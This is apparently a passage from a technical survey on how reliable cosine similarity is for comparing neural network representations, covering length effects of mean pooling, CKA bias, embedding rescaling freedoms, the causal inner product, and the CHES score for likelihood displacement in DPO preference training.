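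Training usually determines which group an encoder falls into, but there were two exceptions. E5-Mistral was trained contrastively, but it has 2.6% of its variance in one coordinate, and the alternatives helped it. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model with only 0.5% of its variance in one coordinate, and the alternatives did not help it. Parupudi concludes that the geometry matters, not the training. Two encoders are weak evidence for that, particularly with a cutoff at 1%, but the gain also correlated with the variance share at 0.95 among the nine uneven encoders.

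### What happens without the strongest directions?

Parupudi also removed each encoder's strongest principal directions and rescored everything. On the uneven encoders, cosine's average Spearman correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.364 with one direction removed and to 0.417 with ten. Removing ten also cut the other measures' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%, so the improvement does not come simply from having fewer dimensions.

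Removing the top ten directions from the even encoders lowered cosine's score by 0.014. The strongest directions in those encoders carry useful information. Those in the uneven encoders may carry some too, so Parupudi does not treat the experiment as conclusive proof of cause.

Removing the dominant directions raised cosine's score to 0.417. The best alternative measure scored about 0.379 on the uncorrected vectors, so correcting the vectors helped more than changing the formula. But the even encoders averaged 0.602, so the removal closed only about a third of the gap between the groups. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects what the encoders learned about meaning.

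The study covers short, mostly English texts, so its 1% cutoff may not suit long documents or other languages. GPT-2 is an extreme case that strengthens the main correlation, although the correlation is still 0.91 without it. Eight of the nine models in the uneven group were plain language models, which is a concern for alignment tools because many of them compare the hidden states of such models.

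### Why do longer texts look more alike?

Text length can also change the order of pairs, even when every coordinate has the same variance. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, by Mitra and Kumar, derives the effect from a simple model. Each token's hidden state is the shared mean μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The average of m such states is

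x̄ = μ + (σ/√m) ε

where ε is random noise with an average squared length of d. Take a second text of n tokens with average ȳ. The noise in one text is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the inner product of x̄ and ȳ is about ‖μ‖². The squared length of x̄ is about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m, and that of ȳ is about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

cos(x̄, ȳ) ≈ ‖μ‖² / √((‖μ‖² + σ²d/m)(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n))

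which rises with both m and n. For unrelated texts of equal length, this is the formula given earlier for pooled states.

Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors that had no content in common, with d = 4,096, a shared mean of length 10 and σ = 1. Here ‖μ‖² is 100 and σ²d is 4,096, so two single tokens have an expected cosine of 100/4,196, or about 0.02. Two 100-token averages have a cosine of 100/(100 + 40.96), or about 0.71. A 100-token average and a 30-token average have a cosine of about 0.55.

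The effect can easily reverse a ranking. In this setting, two unrelated 30-token texts have a cosine of 0.42. If two 30-token texts are related, and the cosine between their averaged deviations from the mean is 0.3, their score rises to 0.60. That is still below the 0.71 of two unrelated 100-token texts. The short texts' deviations would need a cosine of 0.5 to match that score.

The paper describes the size of the effect as growing in proportion to anisotropy, which it measures by ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖². This is backwards, because a longer shared mean makes a space more anisotropic but makes this ratio smaller. We call the ratio κ, since ρ already stands for the cosine between deviations here. To see what the formula does imply, we can vary the length of the mean while keeping the noise fixed.

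| Length of the shared mean | κ | Two unrelated 30-token texts | Two unrelated 100-token texts | Cosine between deviations that the short pair needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The gap between short and long pairs is widest in the middle row, because every score is close to 1 when the shared mean is very long and close to 0 when it is very short. But the last column, which equals (1 − 30/100)/(1 + κ/100), keeps rising as the mean gets longer. So the paper's claim holds for the ranking but not for the size of the gap. A tool whose scores all fall between 0.97 and 0.99 may seem to have almost no length effect and still put many pairs in the wrong order.

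### How large is the length effect in real models?

Mitra and Kumar tested four code models on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier research had suggested that such models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar measured this "Python proximity" as how much more similar a language is to Python than to the other languages. The ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained 72% of the variation in Python proximity between problems for CodeLlama-7B, 75% for its Python version, 67% for CodeLlama-13B and 52% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio between sentences and their translations explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for English and French and 33% for English and German.

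These figures show a strong association with length, but the paper's explanation of the Python result does not follow from its own formula. The paper attributes Python's similarity to the other languages to its short solutions. Under the formula, shorter texts have lower cosines, so length should make Python look less similar, though the effect is smaller when its solutions are nearly as long as the rest. Length may therefore have hidden some of Python's similarity to the other languages.

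The length ratio also doesn't fully determine the cosine. The formula gives a cosine of 0.55 for lengths of 100 and 30 tokens but 0.79 for lengths of 100 and 333 tokens, although the ratio is 0.3 in both cases.

Liu and Shu (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, changing only the length. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. In DeBERTa, a transformer not trained for sentence similarity, the average cosine between different comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Contrastive training does not reliably remove this effect. Of two contrastively trained encoders, BGE showed an even larger rise, from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

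Liu and Shu checked a result one of them had reported earlier, that comments by conservative users of a political forum grew more alike after late 2022, relative to those of liberal users on a similar forum. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. The replacements reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the two groups. The conservative users' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and this showed up in the cosine as a change in similarity.

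Subtracting the average vector did not stop text length from affecting cosine similarity. In DeBERTa, the average cosine was then 0.337 for texts of 10 words, 0.026 for 40 and 0.321 for 150. In a separate experiment on short stories, subtracting the average and rescaling each vector to length 1 made stories written with an AI's idea look less similar to one another than stories written without one, when they are actually more similar. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so subtracting it left shorter vectors, and rescaling magnified the differences between them. Comparing texts only with others of similar length worked better.

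### Is it length or variety?

Gao and colleagues argue that the distortion comes mainly from variety within a text, not its length. They repeated each sentence of a corpus up to ten times, and separately joined each sentence to as many as nine random others. On scientific abstracts, the vectors moved closer together in both cases, but about three times as much with random sentences. Repeating a sentence almost always left its nearest neighbour unchanged. Joining different sentences left the nearest neighbour unchanged about 70% of the time, and less often as the texts grew.

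This fits the pooling formula, because the noise shrinks when independent deviations partly cancel, and repeating a sentence adds hardly any new ones. The noise therefore depends on how many different things a text contains, and longer texts usually contain more. The change in neighbours is harder to interpret. A passage made from ten unrelated sentences means something different from the first sentence alone, so some of the original neighbours probably should have been lost.

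The distinction matters little for a tool that compares documents, because long documents rarely consist of one repeated sentence. But matching texts by token count will not fully correct the score if some texts are much more repetitive than others.

### Is CKA a safer alternative?

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing mean-pooled cosine with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare two neural networks, or two layers, on the same set of items. Put one network's vectors for the n items in the rows of a matrix X and the other's in the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from every column. The linear version is then

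CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is itself a cosine, but between two tables of inner products instead of two hidden states. Each table records how similar every item is to every other item in one network. A CKA of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Mitra and Kumar used the tokens that appear in both versions of a text as the items. They didn't average over tokens, so the pooling effect can't arise. With CKA, the length ratio and two other factors together explained 13% of the variation in CodeLlama-7B's Python proximity, compared with 72% for cosine, and the length effect had the opposite sign. In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1%.

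The paper wrongly explains why CKA ignores the shared mean μ. It states that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, and that adding μ is one. Adding a constant vector is not a linear transformation, and CKA removes μ by subtracting the column means. Kornblith and colleagues show only that linear CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and multiplying all the coordinates by the same number. Stretching one coordinate can change it. For the four items (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), multiplying the first coordinate by 100 lowers the CKA between the original and stretched versions from 1 to 0.71.

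Kornblith and colleagues also explain why a similarity measure shouldn't ignore every invertible transformation. When vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items, such a measure gives the same score to every representation whose item vectors are linearly independent. A few hundred token vectors with 4,096 coordinates each would usually be linearly independent.

CKA is sensitive to stretching, so dominant coordinates can distort it too. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's hidden states for clean and altered inputs, therefore deletes the five coordinates with the highest variance before calculating CKA.

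A small number of items causes a different problem. In a wide space, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each item's inner product with itself is far larger than its inner products with the others. Both tables then consist mostly of their diagonals, and look alike whatever the items are. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both sets of vectors have P coordinates and there are N items, it simplifies to

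chance CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

At P = 4,096, this chance level is 0.999 for three items, 0.976 for 100 and 0.80 for 1,000. Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B and take it as evidence that the model represents the two languages in nearly the same way. But they included sentence pairs with as few as three shared tokens, where random vectors would score almost as high. Real hidden states are not random in every direction, so their chance level may be lower, but 0.9997 is weak evidence without a comparison against shuffled tokens.

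This bias also affects tools that check whether one language model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that several of them rely on CKA, which can greatly overestimate similarity when there are few samples and many dimensions.

A corrected version of CKA leaves out the diagonals. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on random matrices, it stayed near zero however many coordinates they added, while the standard version rose towards 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses a correction that works for any similarity measure. It repeatedly shuffles the items in one model so that they no longer match those in the other, recalculates the score each time, and counts only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling usually produces.

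They applied this to the claim that vision and language models come to represent the world more similarly as they grow. The trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained. Chance agreement on neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items, so it doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, it is 1%.

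## Does a model's behaviour determine the angles between its vectors?

A recommender system can predict how much a user will like a film from the inner product of a user vector and a film vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by ten and divide the first coordinate of every user by ten, all the predictions stay the same. But the films' vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98.

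We therefore can't determine from the predictions whether the two films are unrelated or nearly identical. A shared mean or an outlier dimension distorts the cosine in a particular model, whereas here two models behave in exactly the same way but have different cosine similarities for the same films.

### When does training fix the scale?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this problem in matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommender systems. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model looks for two matrices A and B, with k columns each, that make XABᵀ close to X. Each row of B is an item's vector, and each row of XA is a user's vector. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on large values, which discourages the model from fitting noise. Two versions of the penalty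 are common:

(1) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

(2) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, we can replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. This rescales each coordinate, as in the film example. The product stays the same, because (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. Objective 1 depends on A and B only through that product, so it has the same value for every D. But the inner products between items change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ, so the cosines between items can change too.

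Objective 2 penalises the two sets of vectors separately, so rescaling them changes the penalty. If a user's value and an item's value on some coordinate must multiply to 6, values of 1 and 6 give a penalty of 1 + 36 = 37, while √6 for each gives 6 + 6 = 12. Training therefore balances the two sides. The only freedom left is to rotate all the vectors together, which doesn't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues compare this objective to weight decay in deep learning, which also penalises each weight matrix separately.

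When k equals the number of items, they found a choice of D under objective 1 that puts all the item vectors at right angles. Each item is then similar only to itself, although the predictions don't change. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted vectors with 50 coordinates. Three reasonable scalings produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

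Objective 2 gives a unique answer, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that answer is the best measure of similarity. In earlier experiments, models trained with objective 1 predicted held-out data better than those trained with objective 2.

### Shifting every unembedding

A language model's softmax allows another change. If we add the same vector v to every unembedding, the score of every token rises by ⟨h, v⟩, and this common amount cancels:

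exp(⟨h, g_y + v⟩) / Σ_k exp(⟨h, g_k + v⟩) = exp(⟨h, g_y⟩) / Σ_k exp(⟨h, g_k⟩)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 might become 7, 6 and 5, but the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Nielsen and Grivas use this to set the cosine between any two different unembeddings a and b to −1 or +1. Subtracting their midpoint, (a + b)/2, turns them into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which point in opposite directions and so have a cosine of −1. Adding v = −a + (b − a)/2 instead turns a into (b − a)/2 and b into 3(b − a)/2, which point in the same direction and so have a cosine of +1.

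For example, Nielsen's vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. The first shift gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which have a cosine of −1. The second gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which have a cosine of 1. For every input, each token has the same probability in all three versions.

A large shift pushes every cosine towards 1, though it can't set each one independently because the same shift applies to the whole vocabulary. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* reports an average cosine above 0.9 between token embeddings in the smallest GPT-Neo model, compared with about 0.3 in GPT-2 Small. GPT-Neo's average is higher because its embeddings share a large constant offset. Both models reuse these vectors as unembeddings, where the offset doesn't affect the output probabilities.

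Subtracting the average unembedding removes this ambiguity. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) assumes centred unembeddings from the start, which costs no generality. But centred cosines still don't show which tokens the model treats as alternatives. Nielsen gives an example with five centred unembeddings:

(1.4, −1), (1.4, 1), (−0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0), (−0.9, −0.3)

The third and fifth vectors have a cosine of 0.8, but their tokens tie for the highest probability only when the hidden state is zero. For any other hidden state that gives them equal scores, another token scores higher. The second and third vectors have a cosine of about −0.6, yet their tokens tie for the highest probability when the hidden state is (−0.7, 2.3), with a score of 1.32 each.

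### What do angles between unembeddings determine?

The answer depends on how the model turns scores into outputs. A sigmoid classifier decides on each label separately, so it can assign several labels to one input. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it assigns a label when that label's score ⟨h, g_y⟩ is positive. The sign of the score depends on the direction of g_y but not its length, and the cosines between all pairs of label vectors fix their directions relative to one another. These cosines therefore determine which combinations of labels are possible, as Nielsen and Grivas prove. For example, if two label vectors have a cosine of −1, the classifier can never assign both labels. The shift from the last section would change this classifier's outputs, because each label has its own sigmoid and the shift doesn't cancel out.

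A softmax model with hidden state h and unembeddings g ranks token i above token j when ⟨h, g_i − g_j⟩ is positive, so the possible rankings depend on the directions of the differences between unembeddings. Those directions depend partly on the unembeddings' lengths, which cosine similarity leaves out. If three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), every cosine is 1 and the second token can never rank strictly first. Swapping the last two vectors leaves every cosine at 1, but now the third token can never rank strictly first.

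Even the cosines between differences only determine which rankings are possible. Doubling every unembedding leaves those cosines unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme.

### Undoing a stretch in the next layer

The film example applies wherever a linear layer takes a vector as input. If the next layer computes Wh, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is now any invertible matrix, and the result is still Wh. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested how much this can change cosines in two small trained networks. One classified handwritten digits, and the other was a convolutional network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In each network, Cain inserted a matrix after a hidden layer and adjusted the classifier to compensate.

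The predictions didn't change, as the algebra guarantees. The cosine between two hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 in the digit network and 0.05 in the image network. Cain also listed each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after. In both networks, the two lists had a Jaccard index (the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct items across both lists) of about 0.72. This means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed and only 16% changed, not about 28% as Cain reads it.

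Stronger stretches had larger effects. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the average cosine in the image network changed by only 0.08, but 37% of the items got a different nearest neighbour. So a small change in cosine scores can matter a good deal to a tool that ranks items by those scores.

Cain chose these matrices, so the experiments show how much cosines could differ between equivalent networks but don't measure how much they differ between networks produced by training. The networks also had no normalisation layers between the hidden state and the classifier, and Cain says such layers are one reason transformers may have less freedom.

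### Which vectors in a transformer are free to change?

Normalisation prevents the next layer from undoing most stretches of a transformer's hidden states. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged because the root mean square of its coordinates is 1. If we stretch the first coordinate tenfold, RMSNorm divides (10, 1) by about 7.1, and undoing the stretch afterwards gives (0.14, 0.14) instead of (1, 1). But the stretch doesn't affect the state (0, 1), so a fixed matrix in the next layer can't correct the first state without changing the second.

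Rotations don't cause this problem, because they leave the root mean square unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that we can rotate all the hidden states of a transformer with plain RMSNorm together, and multiply them by a common factor, without changing its behaviour. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that if the learned weights in RMSNorm must also stay in place, the only rotations and reflections generally left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. None of these changes affects a cosine. The theorem covers changes of coordinates within one architecture, so it doesn't rule out quite different weights that compute the same function.

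LayerNorm lets the angles between states vary more without changing the model's behaviour. It subtracts the average of a state's coordinates, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, the states (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0. Adding 3 to every coordinate gives (4, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 1), which have a cosine of 0.87, but LayerNorm's outputs stay the same. In models such as GPT-2, a tool can avoid this problem by subtracting each state's average before taking the cosine.

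It also matters whether a tool reads a state before or after normalisation. Doubling one of RMSNorm's learned weights and halving the matching column of the next layer's matrix leaves the output unchanged. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the learned weights can be folded into the next matrix. Each coordinate therefore has an arbitrary scale after the weights are applied and before the matrix multiplication. This includes the coordinates of the final hidden state when it is multiplied by the unembeddings.

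The cosine is just as arbitrary inside an attention block. Stretching every key along one direction and shrinking every query along it by the same factor changes the cosines between keys but not the attention scores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, deletes stored keys according to these cosines. KeyDiff could therefore delete different tokens from two models with identical outputs. Many models also rotate pairs of query and key coordinates to mark each token's position. This restricts the possible changes, but we can still scale each pair by a different factor, which changes the cosines. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they do dispute that key cosines can explain why.

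| Vectors | A change that leaves the outputs the same | Can it change cosines? |
|---|---|---|
| Unembeddings | Add one vector to all of them | Yes |
| Hidden states before RMSNorm | Rotate them all and scale them equally | No |
| Hidden states before LayerNorm | Add a constant to all coordinates of a state | Yes, unless the tool subtracts each state's average |
| States after normalisation and its learned weights | Rescale each coordinate | Yes |
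| Queries and keys | Stretch one and shrink the other | Yes |

### Does training on cosine remove the problem?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the fault Steck and colleagues found lies in the training, not in the cosine. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the coordinates would usually break that requirement. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the cosine already ignores length and the arbitrary rescaling of the coordinates still affects the vectors' directions.

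Bouhsine's proof omits a case in which the changes to different coordinates cancel out, leaving the vectors' lengths the same. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. This requires a special arrangement of vectors. A real dataset has many items with varied coordinates, and no such rescaling would preserve all their lengths, so Bouhsine's conclusion holds in practice.

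The defence is even stronger for contrastive encoders that use cosine in their loss. These encoders score two texts by the cosine between their vectors, so changing the cosines changes the model's behaviour. This applies to many sentence encoders, but not to those trained with the plain inner product, such as the three fine-tuned in *Relevance Supervision*.

Training an encoder on normalised vectors makes its cosines well defined, but they can still measure something other than meaning. Liu and Shu, for example, found that text length still raises the cosines of BGE, a contrastively trained encoder. Bouhsine therefore goes too far in concluding that cosines from encoders trained this way reflect genuine semantic relationships.

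### How much of the objection survives?

The objection shows that a high cosine between two tokens' unembeddings doesn't imply that the model gives the tokens similar probabilities. The unembeddings of "dog" and "cat" could have a cosine of 0.95 in one model and −1 in an equivalent model. For the same reason, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, starts from the principle that a measure of similarity shouldn't change when the model's output probabilities don't.

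That requirement is sensible for claims about what a model computes, but it is too strict for a tool. Even if an equivalent model with different cosines exists, training may be unlikely to produce it. Weight decay favours some scalings over others, and plain gradient descent never changes the average unembedding. In Parupudi's tests, cosine rankings correlated with human labels even on the uneven encoders, which wouldn't happen if the cosines were arbitrary.

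A developer also has one network with specific weights, and the cosines between its vectors are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this reply, but add that these are facts about those weights and the training that produced them. Anyone making a broader claim has to show that the cosines stay the same across random seeds and training runs.

An alarm or a data filter for a single model doesn't need that much. It needs a test, on that model, of whether high cosines go with the property the developer cares about. What the objection rules out is skipping the test, or assuming that a threshold carries over to another model because the two behave alike. (Steering vectors have a similar ambiguity, because different vectors can have the same effect on the output.)

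### Choosing the metric from the model

If the ordinary inner product is only one of many options, the model's behaviour might determine which one to use. For attention, Yao and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Stretching the keys and shrinking the queries leaves this distance unchanged.

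Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried something similar for concepts. They represent a concept such as male⇒female by the direction of differences between unembeddings, such as "queen" minus "king". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. Park and colleagues look for an inner product that puts separable concepts at right angles, and arrive at

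⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, counting every token in the vocabulary equally. They call it the causal inner product. It amounts to whitening the unembeddings and then taking the ordinary inner product.

The causal inner product removes this ambiguity. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with unembeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so the causal inner product of the first two vectors is 1 − 1 = 0. If we stretch the first axis tenfold, its variance becomes 100, and the causal inner product of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 100/100 − 1 = 0 again. The same cancellation happens when any invertible matrix is applied to the unembeddings. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes neither their covariance nor the differences between them.

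The matching formula for final hidden states, h₁ᵀ Cov(γ) h₂, gives the covariance, over the vocabulary, between the token scores that the two states produce. The corresponding cosine is therefore the correlation between the two lists of scores, which depends only on the model's output.

Invariance alone doesn't determine this formula. Park and colleagues also assume that separable concepts should be at right angles and that there are enough of them to span the whole space. They further assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. These assumptions still leave one free number for each coordinate of the space. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

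They tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except thing⇒part, the differences between word pairs lined up much better than those between random pairs. Most concept directions were nearly at right angles to each other, and the exceptions mostly made sense, such as overlaps among verb forms and among language pairs. They also used the formula to turn concept directions into changes to the final hidden state. Adding the male⇒female change after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and barely changed the relative probability of "King" and "king".

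The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they look. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) applied the same whitening to Gemma-2B, mainly to test a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts. Joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. So were categories filled with random words, and even concepts in an untrained, random unembedding matrix. Random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of only 0.022, so one would expect concepts to be nearly perpendicular by default.

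Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, concede this point and study the exceptions. They compared 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and found that the remaining overlaps followed known relationships between languages. This is better evidence, though contrasts that share a language, such as English⇒French and English⇒German, would overlap anyway because they subtract the same language. Adding the directions to hidden states shifted the scores of individual words but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

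The main obstacle for alignment tools is that the causal inner product works only at the last layer and only for concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Golechha and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness with such a pair. Many of the tools read hidden states from middle layers, and Park and colleagues leave open how to choose an inner product for those layers.

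## Can representation similarity choose which preference data to keep?

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In the older way of training on such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on them and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, it minimises the loss

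−ln σ( β [ ln (π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − ln (π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1.

The loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not on how likely either answer is. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.2. If training lowers the preferred answer to 0.1 and the dispreferred one to 0.01, the ratio rises from 1 to 10 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The preferred answer is now half as likely as before, and the total probability of all other answers outside the pair has risen from 0.6 to 0.89.

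Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss is also falling. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that preferred and dispreferred answers both became much less likely after DPO, and identifies the similarity between the two answers as an important cause. If so, developers could avoid the problem by dropping pairs whose answers are too similar, but they would need a score to find those pairs.

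### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while "Yes" and other tokens became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

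These figures are the largest drops at any point in training, averaged over several prompts. The reversals of meaning didn't last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after 5 steps, but after 25 steps nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens from "No". In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" had recovered by the end. The experiment still shows that displacement can happen with short answers and a small dataset.

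To see why this happens, let g⁺ and g⁻ be the unembeddings of the two tokens. The gap between their scores is ⟨h, g⁺ − g⁻⟩, so training pushes the hidden state h in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. This also changes the score of every other token whose unembedding has a component in that direction. Suppose "No" has the unembedding (1, 1), "Never" has (2, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0), so the first coordinate roughly tracks how negative a word is. Then "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0). Moving h by a small amount ε in this direction lowers the score of "No" by ε and that of "Never" by 2ε, and raises that of "Yes" by ε. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both, because the subtraction removes what "No" and "Never" have in common and leaves only that "No" is less negative.

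Razin and colleagues prove a general version for very small training steps, treating the hidden state as something training can adjust freely. The preferred token's log probability changes in proportion to

⟨g⁺ − ḡ, g⁺ − g⁻⟩ + (1 − p⁺ + p⁻) ‖h‖²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the current probabilities of the two tokens and ḡ is the average unembedding, weighted by the current probability of each token. The part with ‖h‖² comes from changes to the unembeddings and is never negative. If the hidden state couldn't change, the preferred token would therefore never lose probability. It loses probability only when tokens that the model already considers likely line up with g⁺ − g⁻ much better than the preferred token does.

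Razin and colleagues' theorem splits this expression into several terms, one of which is −⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. They conclude that displacement gets worse as the two unembeddings become more similar, but this holds only if the other terms stay fixed. Adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the model's output and the whole expression unchanged, but it can make ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ as large or small as we like. The similarity of two unembeddings therefore can't predict displacement by itself.

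### From gradients to the CHES score

For longer answers, let G⁺ and G⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities, which are the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make each answer more likely. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along G⁺ − G⁻, so the log probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

⟨G⁺, G⁺ − G⁻⟩ = ‖G⁺‖² − ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩

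It falls when ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩ is greater than ‖G⁺‖².

Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive, but hidden states give a rough substitute. As in the rare-token explanation of anisotropy, the gradient for the unembeddings at each position is the hidden state multiplied by the model's prediction errors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the inner product of the errors times the inner product of the hidden states. The error factor lies between −2 and 2, and over 69% of these factors were positive on average across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. They set all of them to 1, which leaves the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

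CHES = ⟨A, B⟩ − ‖A‖²

A is the sum of the final-layer hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and B is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. A higher score predicts more displacement.

CHES is not a cosine. If A = (3, 0), then B = (3, 1) and B = (6, 2) both have a cosine of 0.95 with A, but the CHES scores are 9 − 9 = 0 and 18 − 9 = 9. With θ as the angle between A and B, we can write the score as

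CHES = ‖A‖ (‖B‖ cos θ − ‖A‖)

so it is positive only if B reaches further in the direction of A than A does. It isn't quite a similarity score either. Two identical answers have a CHES of 0, which is not the maximum, and this makes sense because training on identical answers changes nothing. The word "centred" is also misleading, since CHES does not subtract the shared mean. It equals ⟨A, B − A⟩, which measures the dispreferred answer relative to the preferred one.

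### Does CHES find the pairs that cause displacement?

Razin and colleagues calculated the score for pairs from two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and measured how the log probability of the preferred answers changed.

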